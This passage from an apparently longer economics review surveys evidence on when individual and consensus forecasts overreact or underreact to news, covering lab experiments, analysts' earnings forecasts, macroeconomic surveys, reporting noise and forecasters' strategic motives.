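| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
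| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a true persistence of 0.2, a current value of 40 should raise the forecast by 8 points, but it raised participants' forecasts by about 25. With a persistence of zero, each value is unrelated to the last and the best forecast is always zero, yet participants' forecasts moved almost halfway to the latest value. With a persistence of 1 (a random walk), the best forecast is the latest value, and participants did not overreact.

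This may be why overreaction was less obvious in earlier work. Of the ten earlier forecasting experiments that Afrouzi and colleagues list, six used random walks or series close to them. One of the others, by Stian Reimers and Nigel Harvey, had more than 2,400 participants and also found that people treated series with low persistence as more persistent than they were.

Lack of data does not explain the result, because an ordinary regression on the values participants had seen recovers roughly the true persistence. Lack of training does not explain it either. Afrouzi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 204 MIT undergraduates in electrical engineering and computer science, and gave about half of them the formula without the value of ρ. At a true persistence of 0.2, implied persistence was 0.65 for students who had the formula and 0.56 for those who did not, a difference that was not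 statistically significant.

### Which models fail

The estimated adaptive expectations model gives the latest value 83 percent of the weight for every series, which is far too much when persistence is low. Simple extrapolation of recent changes has the same problem.

Diagnostic expectations, by contrast, produce no overreaction when the news implies nothing about the future. Afrouzi and colleagues estimated a θ of 0.34, which fits well at a persistence of 0.8 but produces far too little overreaction at 0.2. Models in which people update slowly or perceive values with noise produce no overreaction. A model of learning in which old observations gradually lose weight did somewhat better, but still produced too little overreaction when persistence was low.

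All of these models predict individual forecasts poorly. The mean squared difference between predicted and actual forecasts was 58 percent of the variance of the forecasts for the rational model and 53 percent for adaptive expectations, the best model. Much of the variation in participants' forecasts therefore followed no simple rule, and the table describes an average tendency.

### What comes to mind first

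Afrouzi and colleagues think people misjudge the level to which a series will return. The latest value is already "on top of the mind", so people start by assuming that the long-run mean is close to it. They can improve the estimate by considering older values, but this takes effort and they stop too early. If x is the latest value, the true mean is zero and w is the weight that x keeps in the estimate of the mean, the average forecast for h periods ahead is

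forecast = ρʰ × x + (1 − ρʰ) × w × x

The first term is the rational forecast and the second is the overreaction. The overreaction is zero for a random walk, which has no mean to return to. It is larger at long horizons because a distant forecast depends mostly on the mean. In the model, people make more effort when the mean matters more, so w varies, but not enough to remove the overreaction. The participants' results for series with persistence below 1 correspond to values of w between 0.45 and 0.63.

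Long horizons separate this account from a simpler one, in which people just overestimate ρ. Suppose ρ is 0.6 and the latest value is 40. One forecaster knows ρ but gives the latest value a weight of 0.6 when she estimates the mean. Another knows the mean but believes that ρ is 0.84. They make the same forecast for the next period and then diverge:

| Periods ahead | Rational | Misjudges the mean | Misjudges persistence |
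|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 25.2 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 24.1 | 7.0 |

Afrouzi and colleagues asked 128 people to forecast five periods ahead and 184 to forecast ten periods ahead. The latest value still strongly influenced these forecasts, which a mistaken ρ alone cannot explain. Their own model closely matched the long forecasts, although they had fitted it only to forecasts of the next value.

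The 2021 version of *Overreaction in Expectations* also reports two attempts to draw participants' attention away from the latest value. One added a red line at zero, the true mean, and the other made participants click on the value from ten periods earlier before forecasting. In the baseline, each extra point in the latest value raised the forecast 0.15 points more than was rational. The red line reduced this excess by 0.12 points and clicking by 0.15, each with a standard error of about 0.05. With actual outcomes as the benchmark, each change removed about two thirds of the overreaction.

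Having people click on the value from ten periods ago is a better test than showing them a line at the true mean. The line gives people the answer, so it should help regardless of what caused their mistake. That single old value has almost no bearing on the next one unless the series is close to a random walk, so clicking on it probably helped by changing what people thought about.

### Adding private signals

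Each participant in these experiments saw a different series, so the results cannot show whether a consensus would lag. Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, gave everyone in a treatment the same series. They recruited 124 students at the University of Osaka, assigned 31 to each of four treatments and told them the formula for the series and its parameter values. The long-run mean was 75 and ρ was either 0 or 0.6. In each round, participants forecast the current value, which they could not yet see, and the next one.

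In two of the treatments, each student first received a private signal equal to the current value plus noise. The noise had the same variance as the shocks to the series, and the students knew this. The table shows slopes from regressions of forecast errors on forecast revisions, with standard errors in brackets. The consensus is the median forecast.

| Treatment | Individual | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
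| Private signals, ρ = 0 | −0.31 (0.07) | 0.65 (0.15) |
| Private signals, ρ = 0.6 | −0.32 (0.05) | 0.76 (0.16) |
| No signals, ρ = 0 | −0.68 (0.11) | −0.93 (0.42) |
| No signals, ρ = 0.6 | −0.38 (0.14) | −0.46 (0.26) |

When participants received private signals, individuals overreacted and the consensus underreacted, as in the professional surveys. Without private signals, the consensus overreacted too, although the estimate for ρ = 0.6 is imprecise. This is the most direct evidence that private information causes the difference between individual and consensus reactions, because participants were randomly assigned to receive signals or not and the task was otherwise the same.

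The size of the lag also fits the theory. For ρ = 0, a rational panel of 31 people with these signals would have a consensus coefficient of about 0.94. The estimate for the mean forecast was 0.51, so individual overreaction reduced the lag.

The slope of −0.68 for individuals without signals requires more cautious interpretation. With ρ at zero, the rational forecast is always 75, so every revision is a mistake. If students had submitted 75 plus independent random errors with constant variance, the slope would have been −0.5 even without any reaction to news.

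Duffy and colleagues attribute most of the overreaction to exaggerated persistence. They regressed each student's forecast of the next value on her forecast of the current one and found implied persistence of 0.54 to 0.64 when true persistence (ρ) was 0, and 0.68 to 0.76 when it was 0.6. Among students who overreacted to private signals, 80 percent overestimated persistence, and 13 percent were overconfident in their signals but did not overestimate persistence. These counts include anyone whose estimate exceeded the true value, even slightly.

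The students' forecasts implied a long-run mean close to 75, so Duffy and colleagues think the students judged the mean correctly. That doesn't rule out the explanation by Afrouzi and colleagues, in which people's estimate of the mean rises and falls with the latest value but is right on average. Forecasts one period ahead can't distinguish the two accounts. When ρ was 0, the students still expected deviations from 75 to last, even though the formula on their screens was 75 plus a random shock, and this is a bigger problem for Afrouzi and colleagues' explanation.

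### Tasks in which people underreact

In many older experiments on belief updating, participants infer a hidden state, such as which of two urns a ball came from, and usually adjust their probabilities too little. Fan, Liang and Peng (2026), in *The inference-forecast gap in belief updating*, gave people the same signals for inference and forecasting. Participants underreacted when they inferred the underlying state and overreacted when they revised their forecasts of future outcomes.

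Suppose a firm is equally likely to be strong, with average monthly sales of 110, or weak, with average monthly sales of 90. This month it sells 110, which makes it 70 percent likely to be strong. The correct forecast for next month is 0.7 × 110 + 0.3 × 90 = 104. Someone who puts the probability at only 60 percent should forecast 102. If she instead forecasts 108, she has underreacted in her probability but overreacted in her forecast, so she can't have calculated the forecast from the probability.

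Fan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to people using different shortcuts for the two tasks. They also found evidence that similarity and timing matter. This month's sales figure looks like next month's, so it is easy to use one as a forecast of the other, but the figure doesn't look like a probability. A yes-or-no question about a future event asks for a probability, like one task, but concerns something that hasn't happened yet, like the other, so neither result applies to it directly.

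Other features of a task matter besides the question. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) use limits on attention and information processing to explain whether people overreact or underreact. In the 2023 version of their model, people first narrow their attention to the possibilities that best match the news, which makes them overreact. They then weigh the evidence imprecisely, which can make them underreact.

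Ba and colleagues therefore predicted overreaction in complex settings with noisy signals, and underreaction in simple settings with precise ones. Their preregistered experiments supported this. Signal strength could have this effect even if people just failed to distinguish strong evidence from weak. Suppose someone starts at even odds and moves to 70 percent after any favourable signal. She overreacts if the signal is right 60 percent of the time and underreacts if it is right 90 percent.

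That fits the results for simulated series quite well. Afrouzi and colleagues found the most overreaction when persistence was low, which is when the latest value is weak evidence about the next one. An urn task with two possible states is simpler, and its signals are often stronger.

But complexity does not always produce overreaction. Duffy and colleagues cite online experiments by Zhaochen He and Simas Kučinskas that split the relevant information between two correlated series. Participants neglected the correlation and underreacted, even though their task was to forecast.

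### From online participants to professionals

Participants in the baseline experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues spent an average of seven minutes on 40 rounds, or about ten seconds per round. Professional forecasters have days to work, with statistical models to use and colleagues to consult. They also forecast an economy whose long-run behaviour can change, so an unusual figure may be the first sign of a lasting change. Paying close attention to the latest figure therefore makes more sense for them than for someone forecasting a series with a fixed mean. Some of the apparent bias in the laboratory may be a habit that works better outside it.

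The laboratory numbers therefore shouldn't be applied to professionals, but the link between persistence and overreaction seems to hold for them. Afrouzi and colleagues found it in one-quarter-ahead forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and in stock analysts' sales forecasts, where they ran a separate error-on-revision regression for each company. Analysts underreacted for most companies, but the coefficient was lower for companies with less persistent sales growth. Persistence thus better predicts where overreaction will be relatively strong than whether professionals will overreact at all.

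The basic experiment also doesn't explain why professionals underreact when forecasting unemployment and short-term interest rates. Participants' implied persistence for a random walk was 0.99, so they reacted about correctly to the most persistent series. Afrouzi and colleagues can produce underreaction by adding noisy signals or infrequent updating to their model, but neither is likely to matter much when a computer shows participants every value exactly.

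## When does the consensus itself overreact?

The consensus underreacts in most macroeconomic surveys, but that result comes mostly from forecasts for a year ahead or less. Stock analysts also underreact when they forecast a company's earnings one year ahead, but when they forecast earnings growth over several years, even their average forecast overreacts.

### Company earnings one year ahead

Bouchaud, Krüger and colleagues (2018), in *Sticky Expectations and the Profitability Anomaly*, used earnings-per-share forecasts from I/B/E/S, a database of analysts' forecasts, for fiscal years ending between 1989 and 2015. To exclude stale forecasts, they took the first one each analyst issued in the 45 days after a company announced its annual results. They used the median of these as the consensus, and defined a revision as the change in the consensus for a given fiscal year from one 45-day window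 to the next. They divided errors and revisions by the share price to make them comparable across companies.

Across 54,090 company-years, the consensus coefficient was 0.165, with a standard error of about 0.016. It isn't directly comparable with the coefficient of 1.23 for inflation, because here a whole year passes between rounds. In the sticky-information formula, a coefficient of 0.165 means that the old forecast still has a weight of 0.165/1.165, or 14 percent, a year later. This is equivalent to a weight of 61 percent every quarter, since 0.61⁴ is about 0.14. Bouchaud and colleagues point out that this quarterly weight is close to the 55 percent that Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated for inflation.

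They also ran a separate regression for each of 6,938 analysts, using all the companies the analyst followed. The average weight on the old forecast was 16 percent, almost the same as for the consensus. More than a quarter of the analysts had a negative weight, meaning they overreacted. But half the analysts had 11 or fewer observations, so many of these estimates are unreliable.

Averaging turned individual overreaction into consensus underreaction in the macroeconomic surveys, but it made almost no difference to the analysts' forecasts. Bouchaud and colleagues conclude that the lag comes from individual analysts rather than from pooling private information. That would make sense if everyone who follows a company reacts mainly to the same news, such as its latest results.

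The individual result is less secure than the consensus result. Analysts were on average too optimistic and cut their forecasts as the year went on. If an analyst is more optimistic about some companies than others, this biases the slope upwards, as lasting differences between forecasters did in the pooled macroeconomic regressions. Separate consensus regressions for each company, which avoid this bias, gave an average weight of 13 percent, but Bouchaud and colleagues did not report an equivalent check for individual analysts.

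Limited attention may explain some of the underreaction. Analysts who covered more industries had stickier forecasts. Those who covered more companies in the same number of industries had less sticky forecasts, perhaps because they learned more about each industry. But these characteristics and experience together explained less than 1 percent of the differences in stickiness between analysts.

### Earnings growth over several years

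*Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2019) studied forecasts of long-term earnings growth from the same database, covering 1981 to 2016. Each forecast is the annual growth in earnings that an analyst expects over a company's next full business cycle, a period of three to five years.

Each December, Bordalo and colleagues ranked companies by analysts' average growth forecast. Earnings per share in the top tenth had typically risen by 56 percent over the previous three years, and analysts expected them to grow another 38 percent a year. The *Internet Appendix for "Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns"* compares forecasts with actual growth for companies with positive earnings. Analysts expected the top group to grow by 39 percent a year over the next five years, but it grew by 12 percent a year. For the bottom tenth, expected and actual growth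 differed by only about two percentage points. Analysts were therefore far too optimistic about companies that had done well but hardly too pessimistic about those that had done badly. The paper's model does not explain this asymmetry.

To test for overreaction, Bordalo and colleagues regressed the error in the average growth forecast on the change in that forecast over the previous one, two or three years. The table shows the slopes, with standard errors in brackets.

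| Change in forecast over | Error in 3-year growth | Error in 4-year growth | Error in 5-year growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −0.04 (0.07) | −0.13 (0.06) | −0.20 (0.05) |
| 2 years | −0.23 (0.06) | −0.27 (0.06) | −0.29 (0.05) |
| 3 years | −0.29 (0.06) | −0.28 (0.06) | −0.31 (0.04) |

When analysts raised their average growth forecast by 10 points over three years, growth over the next five years tended to be about 3 points a year below the new forecast. This overreaction is mostly stronger at longer horizons, which Bordalo and colleagues think may reflect the difficulty of projecting growth far ahead.

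These slopes are not directly comparable with the macroeconomic ones, because a growth forecast made in 2012 covers different years from one made in 2010, and the change between them is not strictly a revision. Using this change still gives a fair test of full-information rational expectations.

The regressions use averages because many analysts drop out of the data. In their later macroeconomic paper, Bordalo and colleagues cite this result as evidence that individual analysts overreact. The regressions do not measure that directly, but the inference is reasonable. Private noise pushes the consensus coefficient up, so if the consensus overreacts, its members probably overreact at least as much.

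Part of the overreaction could come simply from analysts ignoring the tendency of unusually high earnings to fall back, which would lead them to forecast too much growth whatever the latest news. When Bordalo and colleagues added the current level of earnings to the regressions in the appendix, the slopes for five-year growth shrank by 30 to 46 percent but remained statistically significant, while none of the slopes for three-year growth did. The evidence for overreaction to news itself is therefore strongest at the longest horizon.

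The estimates also cover only companies that survived and made a profit. Growth rates are meaningless when earnings are negative, and 31 percent of the companies in the top tenth were losing money. About 40 percent of that group were no longer listed five years later.

### Why the sign changes with the horizon

In a further test in the appendix, Bordalo and colleagues used the same changes in growth forecasts to predict errors in forecasts of the level of earnings at short and long horizons. After the growth forecast had risen over three years, earnings tended to exceed forecasts one year ahead (a slope of 0.08, standard error 0.02) and fall short of them five years ahead (−0.21, standard error 0.09). For a rise over two years, the one-year slope was 0.16, but the five-year slope was close to zero.

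Bordalo and colleagues explain the long-term forecasts with diagnostic expectations. An analyst who sees a company grow fast overestimates the small chance that it is the next Google. The paper's estimates imply a correct gain, or weight on news, of 0.76 and a diagnosticity of 0.9, which raises the gain analysts use by 90%, to about 1.44, so they overshoot. Averaging their forecasts does not remove the error, because they all see the same published earnings.

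This does not explain the short-term forecasts. Bordalo and colleagues suggest, but do not estimate, a model that combines diagnostic expectations with some short-run rigidity, so that analysts are slow to revise their forecasts for next year even while they overreact in their forecasts for the next five years.

Whether the consensus overreacts may depend on the kind of information as well as the horizon. In *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, Matera (2025) studied 35,203 transcripts of calls in which executives present annual results. He used language models to change one aspect of the executives' remarks at a time, such as how uncertain they sounded. A statistical model then predicted how each change would affect analysts' forecasts and the company's later earnings. More talk of uncertainty lowered predicted forecasts by 9 basis points (hundredths of a percent of the share price)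 and predicted earnings by 41. A more optimistic tone raised predicted forecasts by 35 basis points and predicted earnings by 26. If these predictions are right, analysts underreact to expressed uncertainty and overreact to optimism. But they are predictions about edited transcripts, and no real analyst responded to those transcripts.

### Long-term interest rates

A forecast of next year's ten-year Treasury yield has a short horizon, but the yield depends on what investors expect over ten years. Using surveys and beliefs inferred from market yields, d'Arienzo (2020) found in *Maturity Increasing Over-reaction and Bond Market Puzzles* that expectations of long-term rates overreact to news relative to expectations of short-term rates. Wang (2019) found in *Under- and Overreaction in Yield Curve Expectations* that forecasts of short-term rates underreact and those of long-term rates overreact.

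A mistake about persistence matters more for long-term rates. Suppose a yield equals the average short-term rate investors expect over the life of the bond, and 80 percent of any rise in the short-term rate lasts from each year to the next. A one-point rise should then add 0.90 points to the two-year yield and 0.45 points to the ten-year yield. Someone who believes 90 percent lasts would expect increases of 0.95 and 0.65 points. This error exaggerates the two-year response by 6 percent and the ten-year response by 46 percent.

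d'Arienzo attributes the difference to diagnostic expectations, which can't explain why forecasters underreact to news about short-term rates. Wang's explanation covers both results. He thinks forecasters have too little capacity to learn how persistent each rate is, so their estimates drift towards the average of related series. If two series have a persistence of 0.9 and 0.7 and a forecaster uses 0.8 for both, she will underreact to news about the more persistent one and overreact to news about the other. For this to fit the evidence, long-term rates have to be the less persistent ones.

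These results are about relative overreaction and don't show that the average forecast of long-term rates overshoots by much. In the macroeconomic surveys, Bordalo and colleagues found consensus coefficients close to zero for long-term bond yields.

### Forecasts that lag at first and overshoot later

A consensus can also underreact and overreact to the same event at different times. George-Marios Angeletos, Zhen Huo and Karthik Sastry found that after a typical macroeconomic shock, average forecasts move too little at first and overshoot later. They explain this by assuming that forecasters have noisy private information, which slows the average forecast's response to the shock, and that they overestimate how long its effects will last.

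Suppose a shock raises a series by 1 point and 80 percent of the effect carries over each quarter. Forecasters get noisy private signals and use a gain of 0.4, but believe that 95 percent carries over. The table compares their average forecast for the following quarter with the actual outcome and with the forecasts that each assumption would produce alone.

| Quarters since the shock | Next quarter's outcome | Noisy signals only | Exaggerated persistence only | Both |
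|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

When forecasters receive noisy signals and also exaggerate persistence, the average forecast is at first less than half of what it should be, then too high from two quarters after the shock. The initial lag requires the noisy signals, while the later overshoot requires the exaggerated persistence.

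The error-on-revision regression would not detect the overshoot. If shocks like this one arrive every quarter, the consensus coefficient in the example is about 1.1, which looks like underreaction. Once the average forecast is too high, disappointing figures bring it down too slowly, so downward revisions are followed by more negative errors. The revisions and errors have the same sign, so this also appears as underreaction in the regression. To find overshooting, researchers have to follow forecasts and outcomes after an identified shock, which Kučinskas and Peters also recommend.

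Cai (2025), in *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle*, examines the response to news about oil supply that raises the real price of oil by 10 percent. US output falls gradually and reaches its low point after nearly twelve quarters. In the quarter of the shock, the average Blue Chip forecast of output a year ahead falls by 0.1 percent, while output a year later is down 0.3 percent. After about twelve quarters, the forecasts have become too pessimistic.

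Forecasts of consumer prices overreacted from the beginning. This is a problem for the explanation by Angeletos and co-authors, because noisy information should have made these forecasts lag at first too. Cai argues that forecasters expect the current situation to continue. While output is still falling, a forecast that it will stay where it is isn't pessimistic enough, and once output recovers, the same forecast is too pessimistic. Consumer prices respond most in the first quarter and then fall back, so expecting them to stay where they are is an overreaction throughout.

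This is a neat way to explain both patterns with one habit, but it is based on a single type of shock. It also assumes, as Cai acknowledges, that a rational forecaster would have expected the estimated average response of output. The result for prices is hard to reconcile with Coibion and Gorodnichenko's earlier finding that inflation forecasts rose by less than inflation after oil shocks. They used different measures of oil shocks and an earlier period, and they tracked inflation, whereas Cai tracks the price response, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

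Consensus forecasts can underreact and overreact in the same quarter. In *Asymmetric Attention* (2021), Alexandre Kohlhas and Ansgar Walther found that average forecasts underreact to new information overall, as in the standard regression, but also extrapolate from recent outcomes. The outcome tends to be above the forecast after an upward revision, but below it after a period of high growth.

Kohlhas and Walther show that rational forecasters could produce this pattern if they pay more attention to the parts of the economy that rise and fall with the business cycle. Suppose output has one component that rises when the outlook improves and another that falls. If forecasters watch only the first, their forecasts will be too optimistic when output is high partly because the second is high. If they also observe the first component with private noise, their average revision will still be too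 small.

### Conditions that favour consensus overreaction

The example with exaggerated persistence also shows how the horizon can decide the sign. Let G be the gain, ρ the true persistence and r the persistence that forecasters believe in. When a shock arrives, the average forecast for h quarters ahead moves by G × rʰ, and a fully informed forecast would move by ρʰ. The consensus therefore overreacts if

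G × (r/ρ)ʰ > 1

With a gain of 0.4 and the persistence values from the example, the first reaction is too small for horizons of up to five quarters and too large from six quarters on. With a gain of 0.7, it is too large from three quarters on. The same panel can therefore underreact in its forecasts for next quarter while overreacting in its forecasts for the year after next, as the earnings forecasts seem to do. This possibility also matters for AI timelines, where forecasts often look many years ahead.

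Consensus overreaction is more likely when forecasters see the same news, but only if they overreact individually. Analysts who forecast next year's earnings see the same company reports as those who forecast long-term growth, but the consensus for next year's earnings underreacts because most of the analysts forecasting them underreact individually.

Slow feedback may also contribute. Forecasters learn within months if they were wrong about next quarter, but they can't fully score a five-year growth forecast for five years. This would help explain why the overreaction in growth forecasts is clearest for changes that built up over two or three years. But long horizons and slow feedback nearly always occur together in these data, so the regressions can't show how much each contributes.

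Analysts start correcting their forecasts before five years have passed. The highest growth forecasts came down most in the first year, and Bordalo and colleagues found that they tended to fall even without bad news. Some of this decline is sensible, because very fast growth rarely lasts, but some of it seems to happen because analysts' initial excitement fades.

Observing outcomes can also prolong a mistake. In Cai's theory, households see their incomes rise after a temporary boost to demand and mistake the boost for a more lasting one. They then spend more, which raises incomes again and seems to confirm their belief.

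## How well do the two findings survive criticism?

Rational forecasters would appear to overreact individually and underreact on average if their submitted forecasts contained reporting noise, the random difference between what a forecaster believes and what she submits. She may round her forecast, mistype it or send in results from an old run of her model.

Take the earlier panel in which a rational forecaster revises by 25 percent of her private signal. Her true revisions have a variance of 0.25 and do not predict her errors. Now add a random slip with a variance of 0.125 to every new forecast. A slip that makes the forecast too high raises the revision and lowers the error by the same amount:

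variance of revision = 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375

covariance = −0.125

individual coefficient = −0.125 / 0.375 = −0.33

A panel that overreacts by half has the same coefficient. The slips cancel out in the average of a large panel, leaving a consensus coefficient of 0.75/0.25 = 3. Both coefficients have the same signs as in the survey results, even though the forecasters who make these slips don't overreact.

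Slips in the previous forecast also enter the revision. If they have the same variance as slips in the current forecast, the revision's variance rises to 0.5 and the coefficient weakens to −0.25. Slips then make up half the variance of revisions. When slips are equally large in both rounds, their share of the variance is always twice the size of the coefficient. That share can't exceed 100%, so slips alone can't push the coefficient below −0.5. The estimate for federal government consumption, −0.59, is below that limit by only a little more than one standard error.

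### How much noise do the forecasts contain?

Bordalo and colleagues tested for reporting noise by regressing the error in the two-quarter-ahead forecast on the revision to the three-quarter-ahead forecast. A typing mistake in one forecast could then affect only one side of the regression. The individual coefficients remained strongly negative, which makes isolated mistakes an unlikely explanation. The test does not rule out mistakes that affect both horizons in the same direction, as when a forecaster submits an old model run.

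They also point out that they found overreaction when they fitted their model without using the regression coefficients. This evidence is weaker because they fitted that version to the variances of forecast errors and revisions, and reporting noise raises both.

Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, estimated the noise directly from quarterly inflation forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2019. They kept only people with at least 20 forecasts. They split each person's forecasts into a part that moves with news shared across the panel and a remainder, which they count as noise. Their method allows forecasters to react differently to the shared news, so lasting disagreement about how to interpret it does not count as noise.

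The noise was large, at 10 to 30 percent of the mean squared error of individual forecasts. Juodis and Kučinskas then calculated how much reporting noise would produce the individual coefficients if everyone were rational. The table compares that amount with the noise they found, both as standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows what the coefficient would be if reporting noise made up half the variance of the noise they found.

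| Quarters ahead | Individual coefficient | Noise needed | Noise found | Coefficient if half is reporting noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.36 | 0.94 | 0.95 | −0.19 |
| 1 | −0.34 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 0.85 | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| 3 | −0.32 | 0.90 | 0.72 | −0.10 |

Reporting noise could explain the whole coefficient at the first three horizons, but only if it made up nearly all the estimated noise. Juodis and Kučinskas think this unlikely because their estimate also includes noise in private signals, which does not bias the regression. They conclude that the finding of individual overreaction is robust.

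The ratio between the coefficient and the variance of revisions supports them. A coefficient of −0.34 would require slips to make up 68 percent of the variance of revisions, which seems too much for people who forecast for a living. (Juodis and Kučinskas put the share at about a third, but that counts only the slips in the new forecast.)

Less reassuringly, they also found more noise than the basic noisy-information model predicts. The amounts match only if about half the noise in one-quarter-ahead forecasts is measurement error. The last column shows that this much measurement error would account for between a third and three quarters of the coefficient. Overreaction would remain, but it would be much weaker than it looks.

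Quarterly inflation is also a hard case. Panelists forecast the price index itself, and Juodis and Kučinskas converted those forecasts into annualised quarterly growth rates. If a panelist's figure for one quarter is 0.1 percent too high, the growth rate for that quarter is 0.4 percentage points too high. The same error adds only 0.1 points to the year-ahead growth rates that Bordalo and colleagues used.

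A few extreme forecasts also have a strong influence on the estimates. Bordalo and colleagues removed forecasts more than five interquartile ranges from the median (the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the forecasts). In *Biased Surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2023) repeated the regressions with stricter rules, dropping the highest and lowest 1 percent of observations and everything more than four interquartile ranges from the median. The individual coefficients became less precise and moved much closer to zero. Slips may have produced much of the apparent overreaction, but the stricter rules may also have removed the forecasters who overreacted most.

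The best replies to this objection are tests in which random slips can't create a pattern. In their experiments, Afrouzi and colleagues regressed forecasts on the latest value of the series, and a random slip in a forecast does not make it follow that value. Broer and Kohlhas found that the previous consensus predicted individual inflation errors, and one panelist's slips hardly affect a consensus. Reporting noise therefore can't explain all the evidence that individuals misuse information, but it makes the size of the individual coefficients unreliable.

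### Forecasts meant to impress

A forecaster may also deliberately submit a number that differs from her true belief. In 2006, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analysed two reasons to do so. In a contest that only the most accurate forecaster wins, being right along with everyone else is worth little, so she should give extra weight to what she alone knows. If she mainly wants clients to think she is well informed, she should stay close to the others' forecasts.

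Gemmi and Valchev combine both cases in a model in which the forecaster minimises the expected value of

(forecast − outcome)² − λ × (forecast − average forecast)²

If λ is positive she wants to stand out, and if it is negative she wants to herd. When all news is private and everyone behaves this way, the solution is

gain in use = rational gain / [1 − λ × (1 − rational gain)]

With a rational gain of 0.25 and a λ of 0.44, forecasters who want to stand out use a gain of 0.375, the same as a panel that overreacts by half. The individual and consensus coefficients are again −0.33 and 1.67, so a wish to stand out can produce the survey pattern. Herding can't, because with a λ of −0.44 the gain falls to 0.19 and the individual coefficient becomes +0.33.

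Bordalo and colleagues reject herding for this reason. They also checked whether forecasters smooth their revisions to look consistent. Smoothing should cause underreaction even in forecasts of the current quarter, but the individual coefficients were mostly negative there too, indicating overreaction.

Forecasters may also shade every forecast because they consider errors in one direction worse than errors in the other. Bordalo and colleagues consider this unlikely because the average error is close to zero for most variables. But for about 40 percent of individual forecasters, the average error in macroeconomic forecasts was statistically distinguishable from zero. That is far more than chance would produce, so some individuals may well shade their forecasts. Constant shading, however, changes only the average error. Shading would have to vary over time, for example with the volatility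 of the economy, to change the slope.

Forecasters might overreact because they exaggerate to attract attention. If so, they should overreact more when they are named. Bordalo and colleagues compared the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters with Blue Chip, which names its panelists, and the named panel did not overreact more in forecasts of the ten-year Treasury yield or the safest corporate bonds. The individual coefficients, which are more negative when forecasters overreact more, were −0.19 in the anonymous survey and −0.18 in the named one for the Treasury yield, and −0.22 and −0.14 for the corporate bonds.

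Gemmi and Valchev argue that panelists don't prepare a separate, franker forecast for the anonymous survey. Many also take part in named surveys or publish forecasts for clients, and it is easiest to submit the same number everywhere. Any exaggeration would then appear in both the anonymous and named surveys, so similar coefficients can't rule it out.

An experiment described on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect predictions of study results, could test motives more directly. It uses the monthly survey of financial experts by the ZEW institute in Mannheim. A randomly chosen group learns what share of the other participants gave a lower forecast of German growth than they did last time. Experts who only want to be accurate have reason to move towards the others if they think the others know something, while experts who want to stand out have reason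 not to.

### Public information and the Federal Reserve's forecasts

A forecaster who wants to stand out should underuse information that everyone has, because the others' forecasts already include it. Suppose she has three equally reliable sources: the panel's shared earlier view, a private signal and a public figure. With a λ of 0.44, she gives the private signal a weight of 47 percent and each of the other two 26 percent.

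To test this, Gemmi and Valchev added public information to the individual error-on-revision regression. They measured it as the gap between the previous round's consensus and the forecaster's own previous forecast. If a forecaster's errors tend to be positive when the consensus was above her previous forecast, she has moved too little towards it. They ran the same regression on the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts, which are written for internal use and published only after five years. The table shows the slopes for forecasts three quarters ahead, with standard errors in brackets.

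| Variable | Professionals: revision | Professionals: gap to consensus | Fed staff: revision | Fed staff: gap to consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | −0.54 (0.12) | 0.75 (0.07) | 0.18 (0.13) | −0.03 (0.24) |
| Real GDP | −0.34 (0.12) | 0.57 (0.08) | 0.24 (0.21) | 0.22 (0.18) |
| Industrial production | −0.59 (0.15) | 0.79 (0.08) | −0.05 (0.09) | 0.01 (0.14) |
| Consumer prices | −0.48 (0.11) | 0.68 (0.08) | −0.03 (0.19) | 1.11 (0.39) |
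| Unemployment | 0.11 (0.21) | 0.44 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.18) | −0.10 (0.09) |

The slope on the gap was positive and statistically significant for all 15 variables in the professional survey. This result does not fit diagnostic expectations, which imply overreaction to all news, public or private. Gemmi and Valchev conclude that professionals have roughly rational beliefs and exaggerate them. They reached the same conclusion in the published version, *Biased surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2026).

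Gemmi and Valchev's evidence has at least two other explanations. The first, which they acknowledge, is that a forecaster who honestly overrates her private information will also give too little weight to the consensus. The second is reporting noise. Suppose all forecasters are rational and had the same true forecast last round, but their reports in both rounds contain errors with a variance of 0.125. If true revisions have a variance of 0.25, the slopes are −0.33 on the revision and +0.33 on the gap.

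Suppose two panelists each raise their forecast by one point. One was well below the consensus last time, so part of her revision probably corrects an old mistake. The other was already at the consensus, so her revision is more likely to contain a new mistake, and her new forecast is more likely to be too high. Still, noise alone is not a complete explanation. In simple cases with rational forecasters, noise produces two slopes of equal size, but in the professional survey the slope on the gap was always larger.

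Reporting noise also complicates Gemmi and Valchev's disagreement with Broer and Kohlhas, who found that forecasters overreacted to some public signals and underreacted to others. Broer and Kohlhas used the previous consensus by itself in their regression. Gemmi and Valchev object that a forecaster learns only from the difference between the consensus and what she already believed, so the regression should include her own earlier forecast. They are right in theory, but including that forecast also brings its reporting noise into the regression.

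When Gemmi and Valchev used the latest official figure instead of the previous consensus, forecasters still underreacted for most variables, but by less. They interpret this as a sign that forecasters particularly want to differ from the consensus. Reporting noise could have the same effect, because the surprise in the official figure depends on the panelist's forecast for a different quarter.

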